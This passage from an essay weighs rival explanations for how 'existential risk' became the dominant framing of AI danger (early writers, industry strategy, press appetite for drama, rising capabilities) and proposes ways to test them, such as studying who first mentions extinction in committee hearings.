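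The scattered language of advocates bears on the fourth premise, that they wanted other terms and failed to get them accepted. Some terms certainly failed, such as "AI accidents", but "AI safety", "alignment" and, among specialists, "transformative AI" all caught on. Where advocates never agreed on a replacement, it is hard to say that the old vocabulary kept one from being accepted. An economist might answer that difficulty in agreeing is what keeps people on a bad standard, but that assumes most advocates wanted to leave "existential risk" behind and were waiting for each other, and many of them seem to have been content with it.

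### Was it the industry?

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, gives companies a much larger role in shaping the debate than it gives the early writers. It begins with a meeting in December 1953 at which American cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do something new by drawing attention to a possible future catastrophe, which makes documented harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made.

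The argument rests mainly on timing. Official documents on AI risk, such as a 2016 American one and a 2021 one from the European Commission, did not list the collapse of society among the risks. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating rules on existing problems, Musk and other executives signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, but none of them paused their own. In September von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had accepted in the United States.

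In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball says the extinction story was "imposed by the AI industry itself". He thinks companies exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and the public's reluctance to question technical experts. He also thinks they have been so successful that they now seem to believe their own myth, though if they do, "strategy" doesn't quite describe what they are doing.

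The usual reply is that the warnings are older than the companies. Turing described the danger in 1951, long before OpenAI existed, and Ball acknowledges that Bostrom and Stephen Hawking had been issuing warnings for years. This shows that the industry didn't make up the story, but it does little to rebut the claim that the industry spread it, because a company can easily use an old story for a new purpose.

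Kayser-Bril's dates are the weaker part of the case. The official documents that ignored catastrophe came before ChatGPT, and the pause letter came less than four months after it, so the sequence would look the same if officials had simply been impressed by the technology. It would also be strange for companies trying to escape regulation to request liability and tracking of computing power, as the letter did. Kayser-Bril observes that even the nuclear industry always played down its risk of catastrophe. That could mean AI executives discovered an effective new tactic, or that frightening people is usually bad for business and some executives are sincere. Coxon, for one, gave up equity to leave Anthropic.

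### Reporters and better machines

Reporters may simply prefer a dramatic story. About two weeks after Wiener's lecture, *Time* ran an item headed "Revolt of the Machines", according to *Norbert Wiener*, an online collection of quotations. The headline had some basis, since Wiener had discussed Butler's prediction that machines would dominate us, but he had also talked about draughts and bottles. The item appeared 24 years before *The Terminator* and 40 years before Yudkowsky's institute was founded. Kayser-Bril likewise suspects that journalists and politicians found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias.

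Reporters' taste for drama could explain why extinction makes a better headline than a refused loan. It can't by itself explain why headlines about extinction multiplied in 2023, since reporters liked drama just as much in 2013. If it was the reason, the early writers also mattered less, because the press would probably have found a frightening version of the story without them.

AI's growing capabilities explain the timing better. Wiener made this argument in 1960, when he said that thinking machines had made Butler's old, easily dismissed warning more serious. Ball, who rejects the warning, still suggests that Coxon's posts had such an impact because people were already uneasy about how fast AI was advancing.

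But more capable machines also made fraud, surveillance and job losses more pressing, so capability can't fully explain why governments singled out some dangers over others, and it doesn't explain the choice of words. Stone tells a similar story about the climate. Joseph Fourier described how the atmosphere traps heat in 1824, but by Stone's account the public took little interest until 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen spoke to Congress about the greenhouse effect. Stone credits the metaphor, but Hansen was also reporting that the planet was warming. The public heard the metaphor and the evidence together, much as *Superintelligence* arrived during a revolution in machine learning.

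### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations could all be partly true, since one might account for the words and another for the date, but some of their predictions differ.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Early writers fixed the terms | Officials who read Bostrom or LessWrong describe the danger differently from similar officials who didn't | Both groups choose the same words and remedies |
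| Companies spread the story for their own ends | Internal records of a plan, or executives who warn of extinction only when laws on present harms are near | Executives who keep warning when it brings costly laws on their own models |
| Reporters prefer drama | Editors choose extinction over equally newsworthy stories about present harms, whatever the year | Coverage of both rises and falls together |
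| Machines became more capable | Concern rises after major releases even in countries with few AI companies and little contact with the early writers | Concern follows campaigns and open letters instead of releases |

The last row is hard to test in 2023 because GPT-4 came out on 14 March and the pause letter followed eight days later. A release with no prominent letter around the same time would be a cleaner test.

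Committee transcripts could help with the other rows. Stone's sample sorts speakers by sector, and transcripts record the order in which people speak. Someone could find the first mention of extinction in each hearing and note who made it and whom they cited. If it usually came from a company's witness, that would support Kayser-Bril's case. If it came from legislators, quotations from recent newspapers would suggest the influence of the press, and quotations from Bostrom would suggest that of the early writers.
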